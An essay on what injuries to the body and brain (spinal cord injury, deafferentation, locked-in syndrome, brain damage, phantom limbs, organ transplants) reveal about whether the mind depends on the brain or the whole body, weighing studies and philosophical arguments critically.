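Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2012), in *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, studied 30 patients and 16 healthy people. Half the patients had paraplegia and half tetraplegia, and none had a known head injury. Everyone completed a 28-item questionnaire about depersonalisation, a feeling of being detached from oneself or one's body. The patients averaged 41 points and the healthy group 23, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). A score of about 70 suggests a clinical disorder, so most of the patients were not seriously detached from themselves.

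Only three items differed reliably between the groups. Patients more often felt that parts of their body did not belong to them, that they had to touch themselves to be sure they had a body, and that they had lost sensations such as hunger. But some patients really had lost bodily sensations, so agreeing with the last item does not necessarily indicate a disturbed sense of self. The feeling that body parts did not belong to them was somewhat stronger in people with higher injuries (r = 0.36).

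The researchers also used the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the person's own hidden hand at the same time, and many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. They may also judge their real hand to be closer to the rubber one than it is. The patients felt ownership of the rubber hand about as much as healthy people did, but those with normal feeling in their hands did not show the usual shift in where they thought their hand was. Most of these patients had paraplegia, so this is another change in a body part that the injury had spared. Lenggenhager and colleagues suggest that it might reflect reorganisation in the cortex.

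When other researchers tried a similar illusion with virtual legs, people with spinal injuries were less susceptible than healthy people. The sense of owning a limb seems to depend partly on signals from the limb, but it doesn't disappear when those signals stop.

Signals from the body may also help people judge time. Slovenko and colleagues found little direct evidence for this beyond a conference report in which people with higher spinal injuries judged time less accurately.

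### Do feelings come from the body?

In 1884 the psychologist William James proposed that the sight of a bear makes the heart race and the legs run, and that fear is the perception of these changes. This reverses the common assumption that people tremble because they are afraid. The Danish doctor Carl Lange published a similar theory in 1885. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, objects that the James–Lange theory does not explain why a bear makes people run when many other things do not.

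The physiologist Walter Cannon argued against the theory in the 1920s. Cats still behaved emotionally after he removed their sympathetic nervous system, which speeds up the heart and prepares the body for action. Cannon also cited a patient with a neck injury who still seemed to have normal emotions. But outward behaviour is weak evidence of what an animal or a person feels.

For *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966), George Hohmann, a psychologist with paraplegia, interviewed 25 male patients with spinal cord injuries, all of whom he knew. They had been injured between 2 and 17 years earlier. He asked each man to recall a strong emotional experience from before the injury and a comparable one from afterwards, and to compare the feelings.

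| Level of injury (five men each) | Less fear | Less anger | Less sexual excitement | More sentimental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Upper chest | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lower chest | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Lower back | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Base of the spine | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Fear also decreased more in men with higher injuries. Four of the five with neck injuries reported a great decrease, compared with one of the five with lower chest injuries. One man with a neck injury dropped a cigarette in bed, where he could have burned to death, and was surprised that he didn't feel afraid. He described his anger as "thinking mad, not shaking mad".

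The men still knew what they were afraid of or angry about, but according to Hohmann, the feeling itself had weakened. They described their increased sentimentality as tears and a lump in the throat, sensations that most spinal injuries leave intact, so the increase may not contradict James, though it seems to. Hohmann suggested that mild depression might also explain the increase.

Hohmann's method had serious weaknesses. He expected to find weaker feelings, conducted every interview himself, and had no comparison group. The men were typically in their mid-thirties and recalling how they had felt in their mid-twenties, and some thought they had become calmer because they had matured. Hohmann replied that patients were more honest with him because he was also paraplegic. Some admitted that they had given false answers to an earlier researcher, who had found few changes.

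In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher compared people with spinal injuries to people who had other disabilities but normal bodily feedback, and to people with no disability. The comparison with other disabled people is valuable because a disability can change someone's emotional life for reasons unrelated to nerve damage. Those with spinal injuries still reported strong emotions, and many said that some emotions had become stronger. The researchers concluded that people can have intense emotions without feeling bodily arousal, although arousal may add to them.

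Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal cord lesions, peripheral feedback, and intensities of emotional feelings*, repeated Hohmann's study with 37 patients and trained interviewers. Besides asking for an overall comparison, they had patients tick statements about a fear from before the injury and a similar one from afterwards. The statements described bodily signs, such as shaky hands, or mental ones, such as a sense of having no control. Among the 23 people who could recall two comparable fears, the mental score rose from 10.8 to 13.1 after the injury, while the bodily score stayed at 7.6. On general questions about their emotions, patients more often reported an increase than a decrease, and so did those with neck injuries.

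The unchanged bodily score makes these results harder to interpret, because if patients felt as many bodily signs of fear as before, the study cannot show how losing those signs affects fear. Bermond and colleagues think that phantom sensations and stronger reflexes may have replaced some of what was lost. Patients with higher injuries did report fewer bodily signs of fear, but this was not associated with weaker fear. The interviews also revealed a problem with self-reports. About 20% of patients changed their minds about how emotional they had become when the researchers mentioned afterwards that most theories of emotion give bodily feedback a role in the strength of feelings.

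### Newer studies of emotion and empathy

Later studies relied less on old memories, but their results still conflict. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) describes two of them. In a 1994 study by Pedro Montoya and Rainer Schandry, people with spinal injuries were worse than healthy people at sensing their own heartbeat and reported less intense emotions. In a 2015 study by Francesca Pistoia and colleagues, patients recognised emotional faces normally but had trouble judging their own reactions to frightening or infuriating scenes. Lucci and colleagues point out that depression, pain or the upheaval of the injury might explain such results, and they recommend a comparison group of people with another life-changing condition, such as the loss of a breast or prostate.

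Two studies of empathy reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues, 2019) found that 20 patients reacted as strongly to pictures of people in emotional situations as 20 healthy people did. The patients also rated themselves better at seeing other people's points of view (24.6 points against 21.2). They had the most difficulty with neutral scenes, identifying 8 out of 20, compared with 11 for the healthy group.

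Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, compared 15 patients with 15 healthy people. The patients scored lower on seeing others' points of view (16.4 against 20.6) and on concern for others, and they took longer to classify a picture of a needle touching a hand as painful (942 milliseconds against 790). All the patients had normal feeling in their hands, but all had chronic pain, and those who found it more unpleasant had less concern for others. Pain therefore seems at least as likely an explanation as lost bodily signals, but the study had no comparison group with chronic pain and an intact spinal cord.

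An experiment on mice suggests that breathing influences fear, and this influence could survive a spinal injury because air still flows through the nose. In *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*, Bagur, Lefort and colleagues (2021) trained mice to fear a sound. When the mice froze, they breathed steadily, about four times a second, and this rhythm reached the front of the brain through the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell. Disrupting this rhythm in the bulb made the mice freeze for shorter periods, but they started freezing as readily as before. Some of Hohmann's patients similarly said that fear was as strong as ever but passed sooner. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since freezing is a behaviour and not a feeling.

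### Bodily signals and decisions

Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis holds that the body contributes to decisions as well as feelings. When someone loses money on a card from a bad deck, the brain links that deck with the body's unpleasant reaction. The next time they reach for the deck, the reaction returns and steers them away, possibly before they can explain why. The patients with frontal damage who lacked this warning reaction still sweated after wins and losses, according to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (2025).

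If people need actual signals from the body to do well at the gambling task, those who cannot receive them should play as badly as the frontal patients. In 2001 Nick North and Ronan O'Carroll gave the task to people with spinal cord injuries in the neck and found that they did about as well as healthy people. In 2004 Hannah Heims and colleagues tested people with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate, blood pressure and sweating. These patients produce little of the bodily reaction, yet they did at least as well as healthy people.

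Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the vagus nerve and the face still send signals to the brain after a spinal injury. In a small 2004 study, people with epilepsy made better choices in the gambling task when an implant stimulated their vagus nerve. This reply is less convincing for autonomic failure, which also disrupts the vagus nerve's control of the heart.

Damasio also allowed for decisions that do not involve the body. *Unconscious knowledge* (2011) says the brain may use an "as-if body loop", re-creating the pattern that a bodily reaction would have produced. A patient with a spinal injury could then play well by using the brain's representation of a reaction that the body no longer signals. This version of the hypothesis concerns the brain's representation of the body, which is the kind of embodiment Goldman defends, so the results from patients with spinal injuries do not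 count against it.

The task may also be easy enough to do without gut feelings. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players closely and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they began to choose well. Patients could therefore succeed by reasoning alone. Still, their results are strong evidence that people can learn to avoid bad decks without signals from the spinal cord.

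### Ian Waterman

Ian Waterman, an Englishman known in the literature as IW, lost his sense of touch and position below the neck at 19, after a viral infection. Unlike someone with a spinal injury, he could still send commands to his muscles, but could not tell where his limbs were without looking. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* (2014) describes how he learned to move again by watching his body and planning every action. Even sitting upright takes concentration, and a head cold can force him to bed. He still feels temperature. Researchers long thought he felt pain normally too, but *The importance of visual control and biomechanics* (2022) notes that later tests found some impairment.

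Waterman told his life story in detail to the neurologist Jonathan Cole, who published a book about him in 1991, so losing these signals had not caused anything like Molaison's amnesia. But on a mental rotation task in *The Effect of Chronic Deafferentation on Mental Imagery* (Ter Horst, Cole and colleagues, 2012), he was worse than healthy people at imagining movement and better at visual imagery. The researchers concluded that signals from the body are crucial for staying able to imagine how a movement feels. But D.C., who was born without typical arms, judged pictures of hands normally, so other people may manage such tasks without those signals.

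The loss also affected how Waterman judged other people's actions. In 2005 Simone Bosbach, Cole and colleagues showed videos of people lifting boxes to Waterman and to a woman known as GL, who has a similar condition. According to *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* (2018), GL has no feeling from the mouth down. Both could judge how heavy a box was. But the researchers had sometimes misled the lifter about the weight, and Waterman and GL were worse than healthy people at telling whether the lifter had expected a different weight.

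This fits the idea that people use their own experience of movement to interpret what others expect, and that motor simulation may help with difficult judgements. But Waterman and GL also lift things in an unusual way, guided by sight, so they may have known less about how a healthy person reacts when a box is lighter than expected. With only two participants, the study cannot separate these explanations.

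### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually after a stroke in the brainstem. Most can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. In 1997 the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby published a memoir dictated by blinking as an assistant recited the alphabet.

In 2008 Caroline Schnakers and colleagues tested ten people with locked-in syndrome, using questions they could answer with their eyes. Those with damage only in the brainstem had largely normal memory, attention and reasoning, but those with damage elsewhere in the brain tended to have problems. Massimiliano Conson and colleagues, however, found that patients with the syndrome had trouble judging whether pictures showed left or right hands. Moro and colleagues caution that the syndrome is rare, that patients are difficult to test, and that the brainstem damage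 may disrupt connections within the brain.

*Synchrony in neural and visceral systems* (2026) proposes that consciousness depends partly on rhythms from the inner organs. People with complete injuries at the top of the spinal cord challenge this theory because they remain fully aware. The paper argues that the injury changes what they are aware of, especially their own body, but preserves awareness itself. That is plausible, but the vagus nerve still carries signals from the heart and gut in these patients, so their cases cannot show whether awareness would survive without any signals from the inner organs. Locked-in syndrome cannot show this either, because many people with it can still feel their bodies though they cannot move them.

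## What the cases imply about where the mind is

Brain damage can remove memories, concepts and traits of character, and many people conclude that the mind cannot exist without the brain. Gennaro and Fishman (2015), in *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated*, use such evidence to argue against life after death. Their argument has five steps:

1. Damage to the brain impairs or destroys particular mental abilities, including memory, understanding, emotion and decision-making.
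2. The best explanation is that these abilities depend on a working brain for their existence, and not only for their expression in speech and behaviour.
3. The same is true of all other conscious mental activity.
4. A person therefore needs a working brain to be conscious at all.
5. The brain stops working at death, so consciousness ends then too.

Gennaro and Fishman call the fourth step the dependence thesis. It doesn't require each mental function to have its own place in the brain, since a function could be spread across the whole brain. It also doesn't require the mind and the brain to be the same thing. Many modern dualists think that experiences have non-physical properties but accept that there would be no experiences without a brain.

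Under the thesis, a working brain is necessary for consciousness but need not be sufficient, so someone who believes that thinking also requires a living body can accept all five steps.

### Is the brain only an instrument?

Substance dualists believe the mind is a non-physical thing, and some of them reject the second step. They compare the brain to a television set, which receives a signal but does not create it, so breaking the set spoils the picture without harming the signal. On this instrument theory, a brain injury stops the mind from expressing itself without harming the mind itself.

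The instrument theory describes locked-in syndrome quite well, because patients know what they want to say and cannot say it. It doesn't describe amnesia, since Molaison could not recall his conversations even privately. The philosopher C. D. Broad made this objection in 1925, as Gennaro and Fishman recount. If a man loses some memories after a head injury and later regains them, it seems to him that the contents of his mind have changed, not his ability to report them. Broad also imagined a kind, cheerful man who becomes gloomy and murderous after an injury. A defender of the theory would have to say that the man is still kind and that his damaged brain makes him express his kindness through violence.

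Brain damage can also change what people believe. Some patients with a paralysed arm insist that nothing is wrong with it, or that they just slept on it. If the damage had only cut a healthy mind off from the arm, that mind ought to notice that it could no longer move the arm.

Roger Sperry tested patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In one experiment, a patient saw a dollar sign on the left and a question mark on the right. His left hand drew the dollar sign, but he said he had drawn a question mark. Researchers still disagree about whether such patients have two streams of consciousness, but a person with a single undamaged mind should have known what he had just drawn.

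Lycan (2009), who rejects dualism, offers a better defence of it in *Giving Dualism its Due*. He responds to Paul Churchland, who had argued that reasoning and emotion should be nearly immune to brain damage if the mind used the brain only to receive sensations and carry out decisions. Lycan replies that dualists need not limit the brain to these two roles, and that Descartes knew how closely mental life depends on the brain. Visual experience contains much more information than the signals that reach the eye, so the brain may have to do an enormous amount of processing for the mind. The mind might also need the brain for difficult reasoning, as most people need a calculator for difficult sums. Lycan finds this picture implausible, but only because he already finds dualism implausible.

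His defence limits what brain damage can prove. Gennaro and Fishman argue that mental loss after brain damage is very probable if the mind depends on the brain and very improbable if it can work independently. Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence should count:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the mind depends on the brain / its probability on the rival theory)

If the evidence has a probability of 0.95 on the dependence thesis and 0.05 on the instrument theory, it raises the odds of dependence over the instrument theory 19-fold. But Lycan's dualist expects the same injuries to have the same effects as the dependence thesis predicts, so the probability is 0.95 on both views and the odds between them don't change. However, Lycan's dualist has already conceded that a living person's memory and reasoning depend on the brain. Broad thought that whatever remained of the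 mind after such concessions was too indefinite to be called a mind.

Other dualists accept that people need a brain to think, but only while they are alive. In 1906 the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart suggested that the body might create this need, which would then end at death. According to the related filter theory, the brain restricts the mind. Gennaro and Fishman object that damaging a filter should let more through, whereas brain damage usually impairs the mind. That is a good objection to a simple filter, but McTaggart could reply that only death lifts the restriction. No injury to a living person could test his claim, and Gennaro and Fishman reasonably ask what evidence could count against it.

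### Unexpected lucidity in late dementia

Defenders of the filter theory often cite people with advanced dementia who suddenly recognise their relatives and talk sensibly, sometimes shortly before they die. The biologist Michael Nahm named this "terminal lucidity" in 2009. In 2021 Alexander Batthyány and Bruce Greyson published 124 such cases in people with dementia. In more than 80% of them, the observer reported that memory, orientation and speech had returned completely. Most of the patients died within hours or days.

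If a woman who has not recognized her daughter for a year correctly recalls their holidays together, her memories of the holidays must have survived. She was unable to reach them, like the mice that remembered a shock only when light activated the right cells. The memories could still have been in her brain, since even severe Alzheimer's disease leaves many nerve cells alive. A change in medication, stress hormones or an infection might briefly help the surviving tissue work better. Many people with dementia, especially dementia with Lewy bodies, have good and bad days.

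The reports of lucid episodes are too weak to show how much memory comes back. People who witnessed a striking episode were more likely to report it, and they usually described it from memory. To a grieving family, a patient who greets her daughter by name may seem fully recovered, although the greeting requires very little recall. Later surveys of family caregivers by Joan Griffin and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic suggest that lucid episodes do not always mean death is near.

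In a proper test, researchers would repeatedly ask questions with checkable answers before and during an episode, and would also record brain activity. Evidence for the filter theory would have to show a patient recalling things after losing the tissue needed to store them. Nobody appears to have documented such a case.

### Living with half a brain

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, usually in a child. The operation leaves patients weak on one side of the body and blind in half their visual field. Many also have learning difficulties, often because of the disease that caused the epilepsy. Yet many can hold a conversation, remember their lives and go to school or work.

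In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had had a hemisphere removed in childhood. The remaining hemisphere had the usual brain networks, with stronger connections between them than in other people. In 2022 Michael Granovetter, Marlene Behrmann and colleagues tested 40 people who had had similar operations. Whichever hemisphere they had kept, they could tell faces apart and tell words apart more than 80% of the time, though they did worse than people with both hemispheres.

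Adults recover less than children. In 1966 Aaron Smith described a man who had lost his left hemisphere at 47 because of a tumour. He could understand some speech but say very little at first. Where a function ends up in the brain therefore depends partly on the person's age at injury.

The effect of brain damage also depends on how quickly the damage occurs. Frisch (2014), in *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological*, notes that slow-growing tumours can reach several centimetres across, with seizures rather than any loss of mental ability as the first symptom. Biologists use the term degeneracy for this capacity of different structures to do the same job.

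### Are single visual areas essential for single features?

Textbooks associate one visual area, V4, with colour and another, MT, with motion. Much of the evidence comes from a few unusual patients, such as L.M., who could no longer see movement after damage to both sides of her brain. Lugtmeijer, Sobolewska and colleagues (2025), in *Visual feature processing in a large stroke cohort*, looked for the same associations in ordinary stroke patients. They recruited 307 people and tested eight features, including colour, texture and motion, separately on each side of the visual field. After exclusions, 113 to 188 patients remained for each feature.

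Between 12% and 25% of the patients had trouble with each feature, but the team found no area where damage was reliably linked to such trouble. The same method did link blindness in half of the visual field to damage in the primary visual cortex and neighbouring areas, so it could detect a strong effect. When the team also counted areas that a lesion had probably cut off from the rest of the brain, they found a link only for motion, and it was not with MT.

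Griffis and Boes (2025), in *Lack of statistical significance is not evidence against modularity*, objected to this interpretation and wanted V4 and MT tested directly, because searching about 120 areas at once requires a much stricter significance threshold. Lugtmeijer, de Haan and Scholte (2025), in *Reply*, answered that damage to an essential area should have an obvious effect even without a separate test. Only four of their nine patients with MT damage had trouble seeing motion, and 21 of the 25 patients with such trouble had no MT damage.

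Those numbers are less decisive than the reply suggests. If the nine patients with MT damage were among the 113 in the motion analysis, 44% of them had trouble with motion, compared with 20% of the other patients (21 of 104). An excess at least that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The figures are evidence against the idea that any damage to MT abolishes the perception of motion, but MT could still play a substantial role in it. The original paper also acknowledged that it had too few patients with MT damage to draw reliable conclusions.

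MT may matter more when other visual areas are damaged. *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia* describes 39 people who were blind in half of their visual field. The eight with any damage to MT or the area next to it scored no better than chance at detecting motion. They did equally badly with faces and places, so the area mattered for more than motion.

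The older cases may also overstate how neatly the brain divides its work. Robotham, Rice and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions*, note that most knowledge of how strokes affect higher-level vision comes from single patients chosen for their symptoms. One such patient can prove that brain damage can impair one ability without the other, but not that it usually does. The dependence thesis would be unaffected if each ability turned out to involve more of the brain than textbooks suggest.

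### What embodied and enactive theorists reply

Frisch thinks that evidence from patients with brain damage supports neither the claim that mental functions have their own places in the brain nor the separate claim that the brain produces them internally. He draws on Kurt Goldstein, a German neurologist who treated soldiers injured in the First World War and found that a local injury almost never removed one ability without affecting any others. Patients also reorganised their lives around the injury, for example by keeping everything in strict order or avoiding situations they could no longer manage. Goldstein concluded that doctors had to study a changed person in their surroundings rather than a missing function.

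His advice is sound, because a patient's behaviour reflects coping as well as damage. But the comparison between injuries still holds, because people who lose an arm also reorganise their lives and don't become amnesic.

Enactive theorists hold that a mind arises from the activity of a whole living being in its surroundings. One of their replies is that an amputee's brain has kept what a life with two hands built. Meijsing (2003) gives an example in *Phantoms and Movements, Or, Are We Really Just Our Brains?* Most people don't know how to relax the large muscle in the middle of the forehead, but they soon learn if a screen shows them how tense it is. Meijsing argues that people can intend a basic movement only after they have made it and found that they succeeded, so a brain that had never had a body could not even try to lift a finger. If she is right, people need a body to acquire certain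 thoughts but might be able to keep them without it.

Another reply is that the brain depends on the body from moment to moment. In 2011 the philosopher Evan Thompson and the neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli considered the old thought experiment of a brain kept alive in a vat. They argued that the vat would have to supply nutrients, remove waste and respond continuously to the brain's own activity, as a body does, so it would in effect be a substitute body. That seems right, but a brain could need constant regulation without the regulating organs being part of its thoughts. Thompson and Cosmelli think brain and body affect each other too closely for this separation to make sense. To support their view, researchers would need to show that a change in the body alters what someone is thinking, and not just how alert they are.

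*Synchrony in neural and visceral systems* predicts, for example, that blocking the nerve fibres from the brain to the ear or eye should make experience less vivid or coherent. The paper acknowledges that nobody has shown the rhythms of the sense organs and the cortex to be locked together in the way its theory requires.

Another reply is that representing a body differs from having one. De Vignemont (2003), in *Ghost buster*, contrasts people who still feel a limb they have lost with G.L., who has no feeling from the mouth down and feels in the dark as if her body has disappeared. In both cases the brain's representation does not match the body, which supports Goldman's distinction between claims about the body and claims about the brain's representations of it.

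### Do phantom limbs show that we are brains?

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans argued that people are essentially bodily beings, because they know their own bodies from the inside. Someone who feels that their legs are crossed cannot sensibly wonder whether the legs are someone else's.

Phantom limbs are a problem for this argument, since an amputee can feel the position of a missing leg. Descartes used phantom pain to argue that a pain felt in the hand does not prove there is a hand. Meijsing compares Descartes's explanation to a servants' bell, which rings the same wherever someone pulls the rope. If signals can start anywhere along a nerve, they could start in the brain, and the rest of the body might seem unnecessary.

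Meijsing rejects that conclusion and relies on movement instead of feeling. Most phantoms fit her view because they preserve the body's history. A phantom hand may keep the lost hand's posture, its wedding ring, or the arthritis that flared up in damp weather. An amputee who intends to move a phantom finger learned to move a real one before losing it.

Phantom limbs are harder to explain in people born without limbs. In surveys Meijsing cites, 7% to 19% of these people had phantoms. In a 1964 study, seven of 13 could move their phantom at will. Another 1964 report describes an 11-year-old girl, born without forearms or hands, who did arithmetic on her phantom fingers. She apparently intended movements she had never made. Meijsing suggests that the brain can manage such movements alone because its commands never go to a real limb, so there is no feedback from one to dampen them. Ian Waterman's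 brain, by contrast, cannot guide his real arms in the dark. Meijsing concedes, however, that the girl's intentions were real even if her fingers were not, and concludes that no existing account of what people are fits all the evidence.

The girl's case is good evidence that a person can intend to move a limb without ever having had it, but weak evidence that people are brains. A person with a phantom limb is still a living body with a part missing. The girl had also been moving the rest of her body since birth, and she had watched other children count on their fingers.

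### From each part to the whole body

People can think without arms, without sight and without feeling below the neck, but these cases don't show that they could think without any body at all. Children can grow up to think and talk after losing either hemisphere of the brain because the other remains, but nobody could do so after losing both. Parts of the body could back one another up in the same way.

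Suppose the body contributes to thought through five channels: movement, sight, hearing, feeling from the skin and muscles, and signals from the inner organs. A person could then lose 31 different combinations of channels, only five of which involve a single channel. A few of the others occur in real patients. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch, and wrote several books. High spinal injuries remove most movement together with most feeling.

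In 2022 Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues described a man with ALS who had no usable movement left, even in his eyes. He spelled out messages by changing the activity of cells in his motor cortex, guided by sounds that tracked that activity. He asked for particular foods and wrote to his young son. He could still hear, and his heart, lungs and gut were still connected to his brain. If someone lost all five channels, researchers would have no obvious way to ask what that person remembered.

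The argument from brain damage also draws a conclusion about a whole from its parts, but it is safer because it relies on losses that researchers have observed. The argument about the body relies on cases where they observed little or no loss. Such cases are weaker evidence because other parts can compensate for a missing one and hide what it contributed.

Still, if the use of the limbs and the feeling below the neck could each make up for the loss of the other, losing both should do much more harm than losing one. High spinal injuries can take away both, yet they cause nothing like the amnesia that Molaison had, which damage to a few cubic centimetres of brain tissue can cause. Memories therefore probably don't depend on the limbs and trunk. These injuries reveal less about the face, the inner organs and the chemistry of the blood, because no patient has been able to do without them.

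### Claims that memories are stored outside the brain

If organs other than the brain stored memories, a transplant might pass them to the recipient. Some heart recipients report new tastes or habits that seem to match the donor's. The best-known collection, published around 2000 by Paul Pearsall, Gary Schwartz and Linda Russek, contains ten cases, each with two to five parallels between donor and recipient. The researchers interviewed recipients, their families or friends, and the donors' families, and everyone knew whose heart each recipient had received.

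Coincidence could produce that many parallels. If two strangers have a 10% chance of sharing any particular taste or habit, their families should find three matches on average when they compare 30 tastes and habits. In a fairer test, judges would match descriptions of ten donors with descriptions of ten recipients without knowing the real pairs. Guessing would produce one correct pair on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. Nobody seems to have done this.

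Surveys of transplant recipients give very different results depending on who takes part. In 1992 Bunzel and colleagues in Vienna interviewed 47 people with transplanted hearts. 79% said their personality had not changed, 15% thought it had changed because they had nearly died, and three people (6%) attributed a change to the new heart. In a 2024 online survey by Brian Carter and colleagues, also of 47 people, 89% reported a change. People who had noticed a change were probably more likely to answer the online survey. In that survey, the figure was similar for recipients of hearts and of other organs, which suggests that any real change came from the illness, the drugs or the recovery, not from memories in the heart. Surgeons also cut the nerves to a donor heart, so at first it has no nerve connection with the recipient's brain. Neither study measured anyone's personality before the operation.

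Animal experiments have better controls. In 2013 Tal Shomrat and Michael Levin trained flatworms to feed in a brightly lit dish with a rough floor, then cut off their heads. After the worms had grown new heads and had one reminder session, they went to the food faster than worms without the earlier training. Cameras tracked the worms automatically, so the researchers' expectations could not easily affect the measurements. Something outside the head had apparently preserved an effect of the training, but it may still have been in the nervous system, because a flatworm's nerve cords run the length of its body.

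In 2018 David Glanzman's laboratory took RNA, a molecule that cells use to make proteins, from sea slugs that had received electric shocks. Untrained slugs injected with this RNA had a longer defensive reflex than slugs injected with RNA from unshocked animals. In 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues found that human kidney cells in a dish responded more strongly to four chemical pulses when the pulses were spaced out, much as students remember more when they space out their revision.

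Both experiments show that past events can leave lasting traces in cells, but a stronger reflex or chemical response is not a memory of a particular event. A heart recipient who had one of the donor's memories would know something specific about the donor's life that nobody had told them. To test this, researchers would have to record the recipient's claims before the two families met, then check them against the facts of the donor's life.
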